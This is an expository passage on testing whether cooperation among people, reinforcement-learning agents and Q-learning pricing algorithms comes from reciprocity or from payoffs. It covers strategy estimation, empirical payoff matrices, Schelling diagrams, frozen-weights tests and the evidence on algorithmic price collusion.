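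Two games with the same discount factor (δ) can produce different behaviour. An experimenter can create a δ of 0.75 by giving each game a 75% chance of continuing after each round, or by giving it a 90% chance and also shrinking the payoffs by a sixth each round. The first game lasts four rounds on average and the second lasts ten. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) compared several ways of creating the same δ. Participants defected more and used grim trigger less when they could expect a longer interaction. An experimenter who wants to change only δ therefore also has to account for the expected number of rounds.

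### Estimating which strategies people use

The level of cooperation alone doesn't show how many participants reciprocate. Response probabilities calculated from everyone's choices together can also be misleading, as in the example of the two imaginary birds. Economists often assume instead that different participants use different strategies, and estimate the share using each one by maximum likelihood, which finds the shares that make the observed choices most probable.

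The researcher starts with a list of candidate strategies, such as the five in the first section. For each participant, the researcher works out what each strategy would have prescribed in every round, given both players' actual earlier moves, and counts how many of the participant's choices match. Suppose the partner's moves in six rounds were C, C, D, C, C, C and the participant's were C, C, C, D, C, C.

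| Strategy | Prescribed moves | Matches | Probability of these choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C C C D C C | 6 | 0.531 |
| Always cooperate | C C C C C C | 5 | 0.059 |
| Pavlov | C C C D D C | 5 | 0.059 |
| Grim trigger | C C C D D D | 4 | 0.007 |
| Always defect | D D D D D D | 1 | 0.00001 |

The last column allows for mistakes by assuming that a person follows their strategy with probability β = 0.9 in each round and does the opposite otherwise. If m of the choices in n rounds match the strategy, the probability of the choices is β^m (1 − β)^(n − m). This is 0.9⁶ for tit-for-tat and 0.9⁵ × 0.1 for always cooperate. Because of the single retaliation in round 4, the choices are nine times as likely under tit-for-tat as under always cooperate.

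The researcher doesn't know which strategy the participant used, so the next step is to average over the possibilities. If φₖ is the share of the population using strategy k, the probability of participant i's choices is

Lᵢ = Σₖ φₖ β^(mᵢₖ) (1 − β)^(nᵢ − mᵢₖ).

Multiplying Lᵢ across participants gives the likelihood of the whole data set. A computer then searches for the shares and the value of β that maximize this likelihood. In practice it maximizes the sum of the logarithms of Lᵢ, because the product of so many small numbers is too small to handle conveniently.

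A common search method starts with a guess and improves it repeatedly. If each of the five strategies starts with a share of 0.2, the participant above has an 81% probability of being a tit-for-tat player, since 0.531 is 81% of the column's total. The computer calculates these probabilities for every participant, averages them to get the new shares, updates β to the proportion of choices that match, and repeats these steps until the numbers stop changing.

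The estimate depends on which strategies the researcher lists, because the calculation assigns anyone using an unlisted strategy to the listed strategies that come closest. It also assumes that participants keep the same strategy throughout the data, so researchers have reason to leave out early games in which people are still learning. Even an accurate estimate shows only how people respond to each other, so researchers still need to check the payoffs separately.

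### When there is too little defection

Now suppose that both players cooperate in all six rounds. Always cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and Pavlov each match all six choices, so each gives them a probability of 0.531. For this participant,

L = 0.531 × (φ_always cooperate + φ_tit-for-tat + φ_grim + φ_Pavlov) + 0.000001 × φ_always defect.

Only the sum of the first four shares affects the result. If every participant has a record like this, the data can show that almost nobody always defects, but any division among the other four strategies fits equally well. More participants or more rounds of the same kind don't narrow down the division. A program that estimates the shares will therefore reproduce the programmer's initial guess about it. For example, it will report 25% for each of the four if it starts with equal shares, and more tit-for-tat if it starts with more tit-for-tat.

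When there are only a few defections, the result can look much more certain than it is. Suppose 62 participants each play with a computer partner. Sixty of them never meet a defection and always cooperate. The other two each meet one defection and respond like the participant in the table. The best-fitting shares are then 100% tit-for-tat, although only two people have shown any sign of retaliating. With β held at 0.9, an even split between tit-for-tat and always cooperate makes the data about 31% as probable as the best fit does. By the usual statistical standard, that difference is too small to rule out the even split.

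A single defection by a partner can distinguish a tit-for-tat player from an unconditional cooperator, but not from someone who would retaliate once and then ignore every later defection. To tell tit-for-tat from one-time retaliation, the experimenter has to vary the partner's behavior more, for example by having a computer-controlled partner defect once with some participants and several times with others.

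The method works best where cooperation partly fails, as it did when Dal Bó and Fréchette compared such estimates with strategies they elicited directly. Researchers would most like to know why the most cooperative groups cooperate, but those groups provide the fewest defections from which to estimate their reasons.

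## Trained agents in simulated games

Researchers can copy a trained agent, restart it and make its partner defect as often as an experiment requires, so they need not face the shortage of defections that limits studies of highly cooperative people. Measuring the payoffs is harder than it was with the jays, which hopped to perches that the experimenter had already classed as cooperation or defection. In many simulated games, agents move around a grid for hundreds of steps, collecting objects and getting in each other's way, and no single step is cooperative in itself. The researcher has to decide which patterns of behaviour count as cooperation, then estimate how much each pattern earns.

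### Estimating a payoff matrix

Leibo and colleagues developed a way to do this with two games. In Gathering, two agents collect apples, which are worth one point each and grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. A hit earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and a capture is worth more if both wolves are nearby.

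A policy is the rule that an agent has learned for choosing actions from what it observes. In Gathering, the method has five steps:

1. Train agents under different conditions. Leibo and colleagues varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed out.
2. Class the policies. Agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals fired less, so their policies counted as cooperative. Agents trained with scarce apples and long removals fired a lot, and their policies counted as defecting.
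3. Play the policies against each other for an episode of 1,000 steps. Two cooperative policies give an estimate of R, two defecting policies give P, and one of each gives T and S.
4. Repeat this with other policies from the two groups until the averages settle.
5. Check whether R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and whether T > R, P > S or both.

The result is an empirical payoff matrix, a table of T, R, P and S estimated by running policies against each other. Leibo and colleagues estimated one for each combination of apple growth and removal time in Gathering. When those settings produced a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and snowdrift games, depending on the capture bonus and on how close the second wolf had to be. Both games also had settings with no dilemma. We therefore need to know the settings to say much about why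 agents cooperate in Wolfpack.

The averages need many episodes when two payoffs are close. Suppose an agent's score varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 50 episodes per cell, the standard error of the difference between two cells is 10 × √(2/50) = 2 points. A gap of 6 points between T and R would be clear, but a gap of 1 point between P and S would not. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take 800 episodes per cell. Extra episodes can't make up for training too few policies, since one unusually skilled defector could raise T in every episode it plays.

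A more general problem with this method is that policies may differ in skill. An agent that learned where apples were plentiful may gather badly where they are scarce, which would lower R and S for reasons unrelated to restraint. Wang and colleagues avoid moving policies between environments by training a cooperative policy and a defecting one in the same game, changing how much the partner's reward counts. They then mix the two to create intermediate policies. A researcher can use this series to check whether the order of the payoffs depends on where the line between cooperation and defection is drawn.

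Each cell averages payoffs over a whole episode, so retaliation during the episode can also affect the matrix, as it did when tit-for-tat turned a prisoner's dilemma into an apparent stag hunt. Retaliation lowers T, so it can hide a prisoner's dilemma but not easily create one. The prisoner's dilemmas in Gathering are therefore probably not a product of retaliation. Leibo and colleagues' explanation of why P exceeds S in Gathering also supports this. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a cooperative agent facing an aggressive one never fires back and never gets that time. The stag hunts in Wolfpack need more checking, because a wolf that stopped waiting for an unhelpful partner could have lowered that partner's payoff.

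### Patience and ability

Leibo and colleagues found that agents that gave more weight to the future cooperated less in both games, whereas they should have cooperated more if the threat of retaliation sustained cooperation. They suggest this happened in Gathering because removing a rival brings no immediate reward and only later lets the agent collect apples undisturbed. A reinforcement learner's discount factor, which corresponds to δ, applies to every step of an episode, so it affects how much the agent values the delayed reward from an attack as well as how much it weighs any retaliation. When apples grew back so quickly that one agent could not collect them all, even patient agents did not learn to attack. Both results suggest that the payoffs mattered more than retaliation did.

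The size of the agents' neural networks also affected their behavior. Agents with larger networks fired more in Gathering but hunted alone less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by noting that aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. Some of the peaceful agents in Gathering may have failed to learn how to attack. Training a larger network under the same payoffs is an easy way to check for this, and worth doing before attributing restraint to either reciprocity or the payoffs.

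### Schelling diagrams for larger groups

With more than two agents, one payoff matrix is not enough. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used a Schelling diagram instead. Its two curves show what one agent earns by cooperating and by defecting, for each possible number of other cooperators. The table below gives invented values for a group of five. Only the row for defecting changes between games.

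| Number of other cooperators | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Defect, prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| Defect, stag hunt | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Defect, snowdrift game | 0 | 6 | 12 | 17 | 20 |

The two payoffs in each column of the diagram show whether an agent does better by cooperating or defecting, given what the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent always earns 2 points more by defecting, although five cooperators get 14 each and five defectors get only 4 each. In the stag hunt, an agent does better by cooperating only when at least two others do, so the group can settle on full cooperation or on none.

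In the snowdrift game, an agent whose four partners all defect earns 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it should cooperate. If one other agent cooperates, it earns 6 by defecting and 5 by cooperating, so it should defect. The group is therefore stable with one cooperator and four defectors. The lone cooperator's own payoff is enough reason for it to keep cooperating, without any threat of retaliation or concern for the others.

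With two players, the left end of the diagram gives S and P, and the right end gives R and T. Hughes and colleagues use this correspondence to generalise the conditions for a dilemma to more players. Full cooperation must give a player a higher payoff than full defection, and a higher payoff than being the only cooperator. Defecting must also give a higher payoff than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases.

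Hughes and colleagues drew these diagrams for two games with five agents. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are left nearby, and an area stripped bare never recovers. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the apple field to clear waste from a river. To get points for the diagrams, Hughes and colleagues restricted what some of the agents could do, then trained the group. Forced cooperators in Harvest could not pick apples in sparse areas, and forced defectors in Cleanup could not clean. The agents that could still clean also received a small share of the group's reward to encourage them to do so. Hughes and colleagues conclude that both games are social dilemmas, but the diagrams show this only for the policies that this training produced, and a more skilled defector or cooperator would shift the curves.

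The rules of Cleanup suggest that its dilemma comes from greed alone, as in the snowdrift game. Each episode starts with so much waste that no apples can grow, so an agent that doesn't clean earns nothing if nobody else cleans. Leaving aside the fines that agents can impose on each other, a lone cleaner can't do worse than that, so fear can't be a reason to defect. If a lone cleaner can collect enough apples to make the trip worthwhile, agents would have a reason to do some cleaning even without reciprocity. But selfish agents did badly in Cleanup, which suggests that the lone cleaner's gain is small or hard to learn.

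Hughes and colleagues then made some agents lose reward when they were ahead of the others, which resembles guilt, and made others lose reward when they were behind, which resembles envy. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, an agent that subtracts β times its lead from its own payoff has an effective T of 5 − 5β. Any β above 0.4 brings T below R, but S stays below P, so guilt can turn the game into a stag hunt but never a harmony game. Guilty agents cleaned more in Cleanup without being punished, but Hughes and colleagues describe them as quite exploitable.

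Envious agents promoted cooperation by punishing others. A fine took 1 point from the agent that imposed it and 50 from its target, so it quickly narrowed the gap that an envious agent was trying to reduce. In Harvest, one envious agent among five could keep the others from stripping the apples. The others' restraint depended on how it responded to them, so this is cooperation through retaliation, although the group lost much of its reward to fines.

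### Agents built to reciprocate

*Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) tested more directly whether retaliation can make selfish agents cooperate. The researchers trained selfish "innovators" together with "imitators", which lost reward whenever their behaviour was nicer or nastier than the innovator's. In one version, the researchers defined niceness themselves, for example as the amount of waste an agent had recently removed. In another, imitators learned to estimate how much each of the innovator's actions raised or lowered their own future reward.

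Groups with one innovator and four imitators cleaned far more in Cleanup than groups of selfish agents, and they harvested more sustainably in Harvest. The innovator's reward was purely selfish, so the imitators must have made cooperating worthwhile for it. But researchers designed the imitators to reciprocate, just as they trained the stooges to do in the jay experiments.

Eccles and colleagues also measured how much the agents influenced each other in Cleanup. They trained a separate network to predict every agent's actions and measured how strongly it used information about one agent when predicting another's actions.

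| Group | Innovator's influence on imitators | Imitators' influence on innovator | Selfish agents' influence on each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitators with a set measure of niceness | 0.97 | 0.30 | – |
| Imitators that learned what is nice | 0.35 | 0.21 | – |
| Selfish agents only | – | – | 0.27 |

The score of 0.97 is convincing, but 0.35 is not far above the 0.27 between selfish agents. The measure also shows only that one agent's behaviour helps to predict another's. Two agents that both go to the river when the water gets dirty would help to predict each other even if neither was responding to the other. Forcing the innovator to stay in the apple field would settle whether the imitators respond to it. If they do, they should clean less than they do at the same level of waste when the innovator is cleaning.

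Eccles and colleagues provided stronger evidence in a further experiment. They took an innovator that had learned to clean, put several copies of it together without any imitators, and let them continue to learn. Cleaning and rewards fell quickly. The copies began with partners that cleaned, so a lack of cooperative partners can't explain the decline. Cleanup with these agents is therefore not a harmony game, and the earlier level of cooperation depended on the imitators.

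### Learners that anticipate their partner's learning

Eccles and colleagues gave imitators an extra reward for reciprocating. Other researchers get reciprocity from agents that maximize only their own payoff, by changing how they learn. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy as if its partner's policy were fixed. In a prisoner's dilemma, this pushes it towards defecting unless its partner already retaliates. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, each agent calculates how its partner's next learning step would depend on its own policy. The agent then chooses the policy change that would give it the highest payoff after that step. An agent that cooperates more with cooperators than with defectors rewards its partner for cooperating, and it benefits when the partner learns to do so.

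Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found that what LOLA learns depends heavily on how a program stores its policy. With the same payoffs, LOLA learned tit-for-tat when the policy was a table of probabilities but often learned to defect when it was a neural network. LOLA updates the policy by taking a step in the network's weights. Their successor method, POLA, instead limits how much the agent's behaviour can change in one update, so two networks that behave identically should learn nearly the same thing.

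The payoffs varied with a single number, f. Each player who cooperates gives up 1, and both players receive f/2 for each cooperator. This gives T = f/2, R = f − 1, P = 0 and S = f/2 − 1. The grim-trigger threshold and the extra tit-for-tat threshold are both 2/f − 1. The table lists the results for four values of f, including 1.33, which Zhao and colleagues used in their tests with longer memory.

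| f | T | R | P | S | Game | Threshold for δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.6 | Deadlock | None below 1 |
| 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.33 | Prisoner's dilemma | 0.50 |
| 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.1 | Prisoner's dilemma | 0.11 |
| 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.1 | Harmony game | None needed |

When f was below 1, every learning method led to defection, as it should when mutual defection is best for both agents. When f was between 1 and 2, ordinary learners still learned to defect, while POLA agents often learned to reciprocate. Both kinds of agents had the same payoffs and memory, so the learning method must explain the difference.

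Zhao and colleagues counted a pair as having found tit-for-tat if it earned more than 80% of the best joint payoff and if each agent cooperated less than 65% of the time after its partner defected. They call these limits somewhat arbitrary, and the second is generous, since an agent can meet it while still cooperating after most defections. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) measures reciprocity more directly as r = p − q, where p is an agent's chance of cooperating after its partner cooperated and q is its chance after its partner defected. Tit-for-tat has an r of 1, and agents that always cooperate or always defect have an r of 0.

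Suppose two agents each have p = 0.95 and q = 0.64, so r = 0.31. They cooperate about 93% of the time and earn about 93% of the best joint payoff, so they pass. But cooperating once lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 − f/2 and raises its partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by r, which is worth δ × r × f/2. An agent gains from cooperating only if δr exceeds 2/f − 1. At f = 1.33 that requires an r of more than 0.5 even if δ is close to 1, so each of these agents would do better to defect. Studies should therefore publish the learned probabilities, because two agents can respond to each other too weakly to make cooperation worthwhile. Zhao and colleagues also report these probabilities, which support their conclusions without the limits.

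"Proximal Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" (POLA) also tested trained agents against a program that always defects. One game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents could remember the whole history. In the other, two agents collected coins on a small grid. Any coin gave its collector 1 point, but collecting a coin of the other agent's colour took 2 points from the other agent. In both games, POLA agents mostly cooperated with each other and mostly defected against the constant defector, which shows that they weren't cooperating unconditionally. If the payoffs were unknown, the same result would also be consistent with a stag hunt.

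To complete the comparison, the agents would need to keep learning while playing against a program that always cooperates. POLA agents have already played partners that cooperated nearly all the time, so we know roughly how their trained policies would play against such a program, but not whether they would learn to exploit it.

### The frozen-weights test

A trained agent can respond to a defection in two ways. Its policy may already include a response, so that it defects a few steps later in the same episode. Or it may act the same at first, then learn from the bad outcome and defect in later episodes. Both reduce what its partner gains by defecting, and both look like retaliation in a long record of training.

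The second kind can occur in a program that stores no past moves. For example, a learner might store only an estimated payoff for each action. After every round, it replaces the estimate for the action it took with 0.9 times the old value plus 0.1 times the payoff it just received. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, long cooperation has brought the learner's estimate for cooperating to 3, and its estimate for defecting is 1. If its partner starts to defect, the learner gets 0 each time it cooperates, so the estimate for cooperating falls to 2.7, then 2.43. After 11 rounds it is 0.94, and the learner switches to defection in response to its partner's defections, even though nothing in its policy refers to the partner's behaviour.

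Freezing an agent's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, separates the two kinds of response. The agent keeps playing, but its weights no longer change. In the example, the weights are the two estimates, and a frozen copy of the learner would cooperate for ever. The researcher tests the frozen agent with forced deviations, and any response must come from its existing policy.

Recurrent networks keep an internal memory that changes during an episode even when the weights are frozen, as in Zhao and colleagues' agents that remembered the whole history. This memory should stay active during a test, because the agent uses it to track its partner's moves. The researcher only has to reset it between episodes so that one test doesn't affect the next.

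In a second step, the researcher freezes one agent and lets the other keep learning against it, which shows whether the response affects the partner's cooperation.

| Why the learning agent cooperated | Frozen partner after a forced defection | Agent that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's policy retaliates | Cooperates less | Keeps cooperating |
| The partner retaliates only by learning | Doesn't change | Learns to defect |
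| Cooperating pays within the round | May or may not change | Keeps cooperating |

If the frozen partner cooperates less and the agent keeps cooperating, the retaliation may still be unnecessary, as in a stag hunt. Replacing the partner with one that always cooperates shows whether the agent needed the threat of retaliation. The second row of the table also applies only if the agent took its partner's learning into account in some way. LOLA does this by design, but an ordinary learner that looks only a few rounds ahead would rarely connect a defection now with a change in its partner much later.

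For a similar reason, Eccles and colleagues made their imitators respond within an episode. An imitator that only copied the innovator's policy over many episodes would give the innovator no feedback on what it had just done. When they removed the reward for matching niceness and kept only the copying, groups in Cleanup did no better than selfish agents.

### Memory

Whether a frozen agent can reciprocate depends on what it observes. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that policies without memory can sustain only mutual defection in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, while one bit of memory is enough for grim trigger or tit-for-tat. A reported rate of cooperation therefore reflects the learning method, the memory and the discount factor together. A comparison between a network with memory and one without may reflect differences in memory more than differences in learning.

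*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports that many early studies let agents observe only their own last action. Once its learning is frozen, such an agent can't respond to its partner's move, so any retaliation must come through learning. Later studies often let agents observe their partner's or neighbours' moves, and the review reports that outcomes vary considerably when two players observe different things.

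The review also describes pairs of Q-learners, programs that store an estimated long-run value for each action in each situation. They cooperated at high rates by playing Pavlov when they changed their estimates slowly and gave the future a high weight. The temptation to defect was small, with T = 1.2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2. A player that defects once against Pavlov gains T − R, then loses R − P in the next round before both return to cooperation, so Pavlov deters defection when δ is at least (T − R)/(R − P), or 0.2. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this ratio is 1, so Pavlov can't deter defection at any δ below 1. Learners that rely on Pavlov in the first game would therefore need another strategy to keep cooperating in the second, and raising T would test this.

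Agents can also retaliate by refusing to play. In Ren and Zeng's model, each agent chooses which of its four neighbours to play with, but must then cooperate with all of them or defect against all of them. It can't punish one neighbour by defecting without also hurting the others, and agents with longer experience learned to avoid defectors instead. Because P and S are both 0, an agent loses nothing by turning a defector away, while the defector loses its chance of getting T. A test that measured only defection in reply to defection would miss this form of retaliation.

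### Exploration

*Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) trained pairs of simple Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, varying their learning and exploration rates. Whether the agents ended up cooperating depended heavily on the exploration rate. The discount factor was always 0.95, well above the grim-trigger threshold of 0.5 and the risk threshold of 0.67, so retaliation could have sustained cooperation in every run. A failure to cooperate at some exploration rates therefore doesn't mean that the payoffs ruled cooperation out.

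Weng and Lee studied exploration in a much larger system, a grid of 900 agents that all used the same neural network and each played a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours. Agents explored a lot early in training and less later. Weng and Lee then stopped all learning and measured cooperation over 5,000 further steps, with the same small amount of randomness in every run. The more the agents had explored during training, the less they cooperated, and the drop was largest where the payoffs favoured defection most. Because the final randomness was equal, the difference must come from what the agents had learned.

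It is less clear that they had learned to defect. Weng and Lee report that with more exploration, the gap between the estimated values of cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero. Their agents chose the action with the higher estimated value more often, but chose almost evenly when the values were close. Weng and Lee counted cooperation as collapsed when it fell below 55%, so agents near that limit may have had no real preference. Neither reciprocity nor the payoffs of a single round would explain choices made without a real preference.

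Two changes to the agents altered the result while the payoffs stayed the same. When agents could also observe the current level of exploration and how far training had progressed, cooperation declined much less. When ten groups of agents each had their own network, cooperation no longer fell steadily as exploration increased, but it was much lower to begin with. Sharing a network may encourage cooperation, because an update that makes one agent defect makes its neighbours defect in the same situations. Each agent then plays mostly against copies of itself, which can favour cooperation without any retaliation.

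In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026), exploration also depends on how agents have behaved, through their reputation. The experiment again uses a grid and the weak payoffs in which P equals S. It is worth repeating with S below P to see whether the effect persists when an agent facing a defector does worse by cooperating than by defecting.

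Weng and Lee measured how much their agents cooperated, which doesn't show whether the agents were responding to each other. Each agent observes only its own last move and those of its four neighbours. Each move is either cooperation or defection, so the trained network has only 2⁵ = 32 possible inputs. A researcher could check whether agents respond to their neighbours by calculating the chance of cooperation for each input and seeing how much it changes when a single neighbour defects.

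When there are too many inputs to list, random exploration can provide the forced deviations. If a frozen agent plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a partner that makes one move in ten at random, about 100 of every 1,000 partner moves are random, half of them defections and half cooperative moves. Comparing the agent's next moves after each kind shows whether it responds to its partner. In Gathering or Cleanup, a single random step means little, so the researcher has to replace the partner's policy with a defecting one for part of an episode, then compare the change in the agent's behaviour with any change in episodes where the partner's policy stayed the same.

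## Pricing algorithms in simulation and in markets

Two firms that sell similar products can each win customers by slightly undercutting the other, although both earn more if neither does. In a simulated market, the researcher writes the demand function and can calculate whether undercutting is profitable. When pricing programs learn to keep their prices high, it is still uncertain whether retaliation is the reason. Each program may keep its price high because its rival would respond to a cut with another cut, or neither may have learned that cutting is profitable.

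### A market with a known temptation

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment. Two sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit, choose one of 15 prices in every round, knowing both prices from the previous round. Most buyers prefer the cheaper product, but some stay with the more expensive one and some buy nothing. If each seller picks the price that maximizes its own profit in a single round, given the other's price, both charge about 1.473, the competitive price. Their joint profit is highest at about 1.925, the monopoly price.

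The demand function gives the following profits if the sellers can choose only between these two prices.

| | Rival charges 1.925 | Rival charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge 1.925 | R = 0.337 | S = 0.118 |
| Charge 1.473 | T = 0.368 | P = 0.223 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The temptation is larger when sellers can choose from the full list of prices, because a seller whose rival charges 1.925 earns the most, 0.412, by charging about 1.66. With T = 0.412, the grim-trigger threshold is about 0.39, close to the 40% that Calvano and colleagues report. They set δ at 0.95, so the threat of retaliation could in principle sustain even the monopoly price.

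### Q-learning

The sellers use Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each situation, or state. Here the state is the pair of prices from the previous round. There are 225 such pairs and 15 prices to choose from, so each seller has a table of 3,375 estimates. Each entry estimates the total discounted profit from charging a given price now and the prices with the highest estimates afterwards.

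After every round, the program updates one estimate, the one for the price it has just charged in the state it was in. Calvano and colleagues give the rule as

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next state),

where α, the learning rate, is 0.15 in their main experiment. Suppose that both sellers have been charging 1.925 and that one has an estimate of 6.0 for cutting to 1.473. It tries the cut and earns 0.368. If its best estimate in the state that follows is 5.0, the new estimate is

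0.85 × 6.0 + 0.15 × (0.368 + 0.95 × 5.0) = 5.87.

The cut raised profit in that round, but the estimate for cutting falls because the next state has a low estimated value. If the best estimate in that state had been 6.5, the estimate for cutting would have risen to 6.08. A Q-learner can therefore learn to avoid price cuts because of what its rival does afterwards, even though it has no model of the rival.

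Each round updates only one of a seller's 3,375 estimates. If a seller never tries a price cut, its estimate for cutting never changes, however wrong it is. Calvano and colleagues therefore had the sellers choose prices at random at first and then less and less often. After a million rounds, only about 2% of choices were random. They ended a session once neither seller's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 rounds.

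### High prices and the forced price cut

The sellers' profits averaged 0.85 over 1,000 sessions, on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. The average was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

Two of the checks bear directly on retaliation. Sellers with no memory of past prices priced almost competitively. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor δ to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 0.16, of which 0.12 could come from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest one on the list. We would expect both results if retaliation held prices up. The δ result is harder to interpret, though, because δ also affects how quickly a Q-learner replaces old information with new. Calvano and colleagues suspect that this is why the gain rose slightly again at still lower values of δ.

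They then forced one seller in each pair to cut its price for one round from the level the pair had settled on, and let both follow their learned tables from then on. The rival cut its own price in the next round, and in most cases both were back at their old prices after five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the first seller's discounted profit in more than 95% of cases. Where both had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small.

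Prices might also recover simply because the pair drifts back to a resting point. Calvano and colleagues reply that after a small forced cut, both sellers cut further in the next round before recovering. This further cut would be expected from punishment but not from drift alone.

But sellers that had learned nothing about retaliation could produce much of the same response. Calvano and colleagues set each seller's starting estimates to the profits it would earn against a rival that chooses prices at random. With their demand function and price list, the best price against such a rival is 1.58, whatever happened in the previous round. A seller that had learned to charge 1.78 in its usual state, and nothing about any other state, would drop to 1.58 after any disturbance. Training replaced nearly all the starting values, but many of the updates came while the rival was still choosing largely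 at random, and those updates also favour 1.58.

This possibility also weakens another piece of evidence. Calvano and colleagues found that larger price cuts by the rival were correlated with higher profits (0.76) across their learning and exploration settings, and they take this as a further sign of collusion. But if sellers fall back to roughly the same price after any disturbance, the cut will be larger whenever they start from a higher price.

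### Genuine and spurious collusion

In a later paper, *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) call high prices genuine collusion if a scheme of reward and punishment sustains them, and spurious collusion if the sellers are merely missing opportunities to earn more.

Studies have found that learning algorithms can keep prices high even when they have no means of punishing rivals. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found high prices among Q-learners that either could not remember past prices or cared only about current profit. Waltman and Kaymak trained Q-learners that chose how much to produce. These learners held back output, which raises prices, and they held back more when they had no memory and no concern for the future. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) report in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* that Hansen, Misra and Pai also obtained high prices from algorithms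 that could not punish.

Calvano and colleagues traced the problem to how such learners explore. In Asker and his co-authors' method, a seller's initial estimate of what each price will earn is far too high. Each price it tries does worse than expected, so the seller moves on to another, and it stops searching once its estimates match its experience. If it tried a low price when its rival happened to be charging even less, it may never try that price again.

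Calvano and colleagues compared optimistic starting estimates with random exploration in a market with two identical products, each of which costs 1 to supply and sells for at most 2. Sellers without memory settled on prices well above cost when their estimates started too high, but on about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, when they explored at random. The same was true of sellers that had memory but gave almost no weight to future profits. As this weight (δ) increased, the randomly exploring sellers raised their prices, and at high values of δ they earned more than 80% of monopoly profits. When one of these sellers was forced to cut its price, the other punished it. This did not happen among sellers whose high prices came from optimistic starting estimates.

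This is a good reply to the claim that all high prices among Q-learners are mistakes. It also means that the initial values in the Q-tables can determine whether collusion is genuine in one market but not in another with the same demand, costs and prices.

### Errors that two learners share

Banchio and Mantegazza explain how learners without memory can keep returning to cooperation through what they call spontaneous coupling. Each learner's experience depends on both players' choices, so the errors in the two learners' estimates become correlated. According to Calvano and colleagues' summary, the learners play a prisoner's dilemma and should come to defect, but they may instead alternate between cooperation and defection because they update the estimate for defecting more quickly than the one for cooperating.

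An example with invented starting values shows how this can happen. Two learners, A and B, work like the memoryless learner in the frozen-weights example, moving their estimate for an action a tenth of the way towards each new payoff. They face the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In round 1, A explores by defecting.

| Round | Moves of A and B | A's estimates (cooperate, defect) | B's estimates (cooperate, defect) |
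|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3.00, 2.90 | 3.00, 2.90 |
| 1 | D, C | 3.00, 3.11 | 2.70, 2.90 |
| 2 | D, D | 3.00, 2.90 | 2.70, 2.71 |
| 3 | C, D | 2.70, 2.90 | 2.70, 2.94 |
| 4 | D, D | 2.70, 2.71 | 2.70, 2.75 |
| 5 | D, D | 2.70, 2.54 | 2.70, 2.57 |
| 6 | C, C | 2.73, 2.54 | 2.73, 2.57 |

B stops cooperating after A's defection, both defect for a while, and then both cooperate again. A earns 11 over the six rounds, compared with 18 for steady cooperation. Neither learner can remember or punish a defection, even though the record looks just like a price war that punished a cheat. They return to cooperating because, while both defect, each learner's estimate for defecting falls below its estimate for cooperating, which hardly changes because neither learner is trying it.

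Freezing the weights reveals this kind of response, because frozen learners without memory would have resumed cooperating immediately after round 1. Calvano and colleagues stopped the learning before they forced their price cuts, so spontaneous coupling can't explain the price wars they recorded, though it might still explain how a pair first arrived at high prices. They reply that coupling requires limited random exploration, and that learners that explore more, or start with neutral estimates, learn to defect.

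### What one forced cut can miss

A more general objection concerns the forced price cut itself. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) is a sceptical analysis of Q-learning sellers that a journal published in 2026. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, it proves that the whole pattern, in which the rival cuts its price, prices recover and the deviation is unprofitable, can come from strategies that are neither equilibria nor punishment schemes. To rule this out, a researcher would have to check every possible deviation. Den Boer and his co-authors did so for sellers with two prices, but listing every case is impossible with fifteen.

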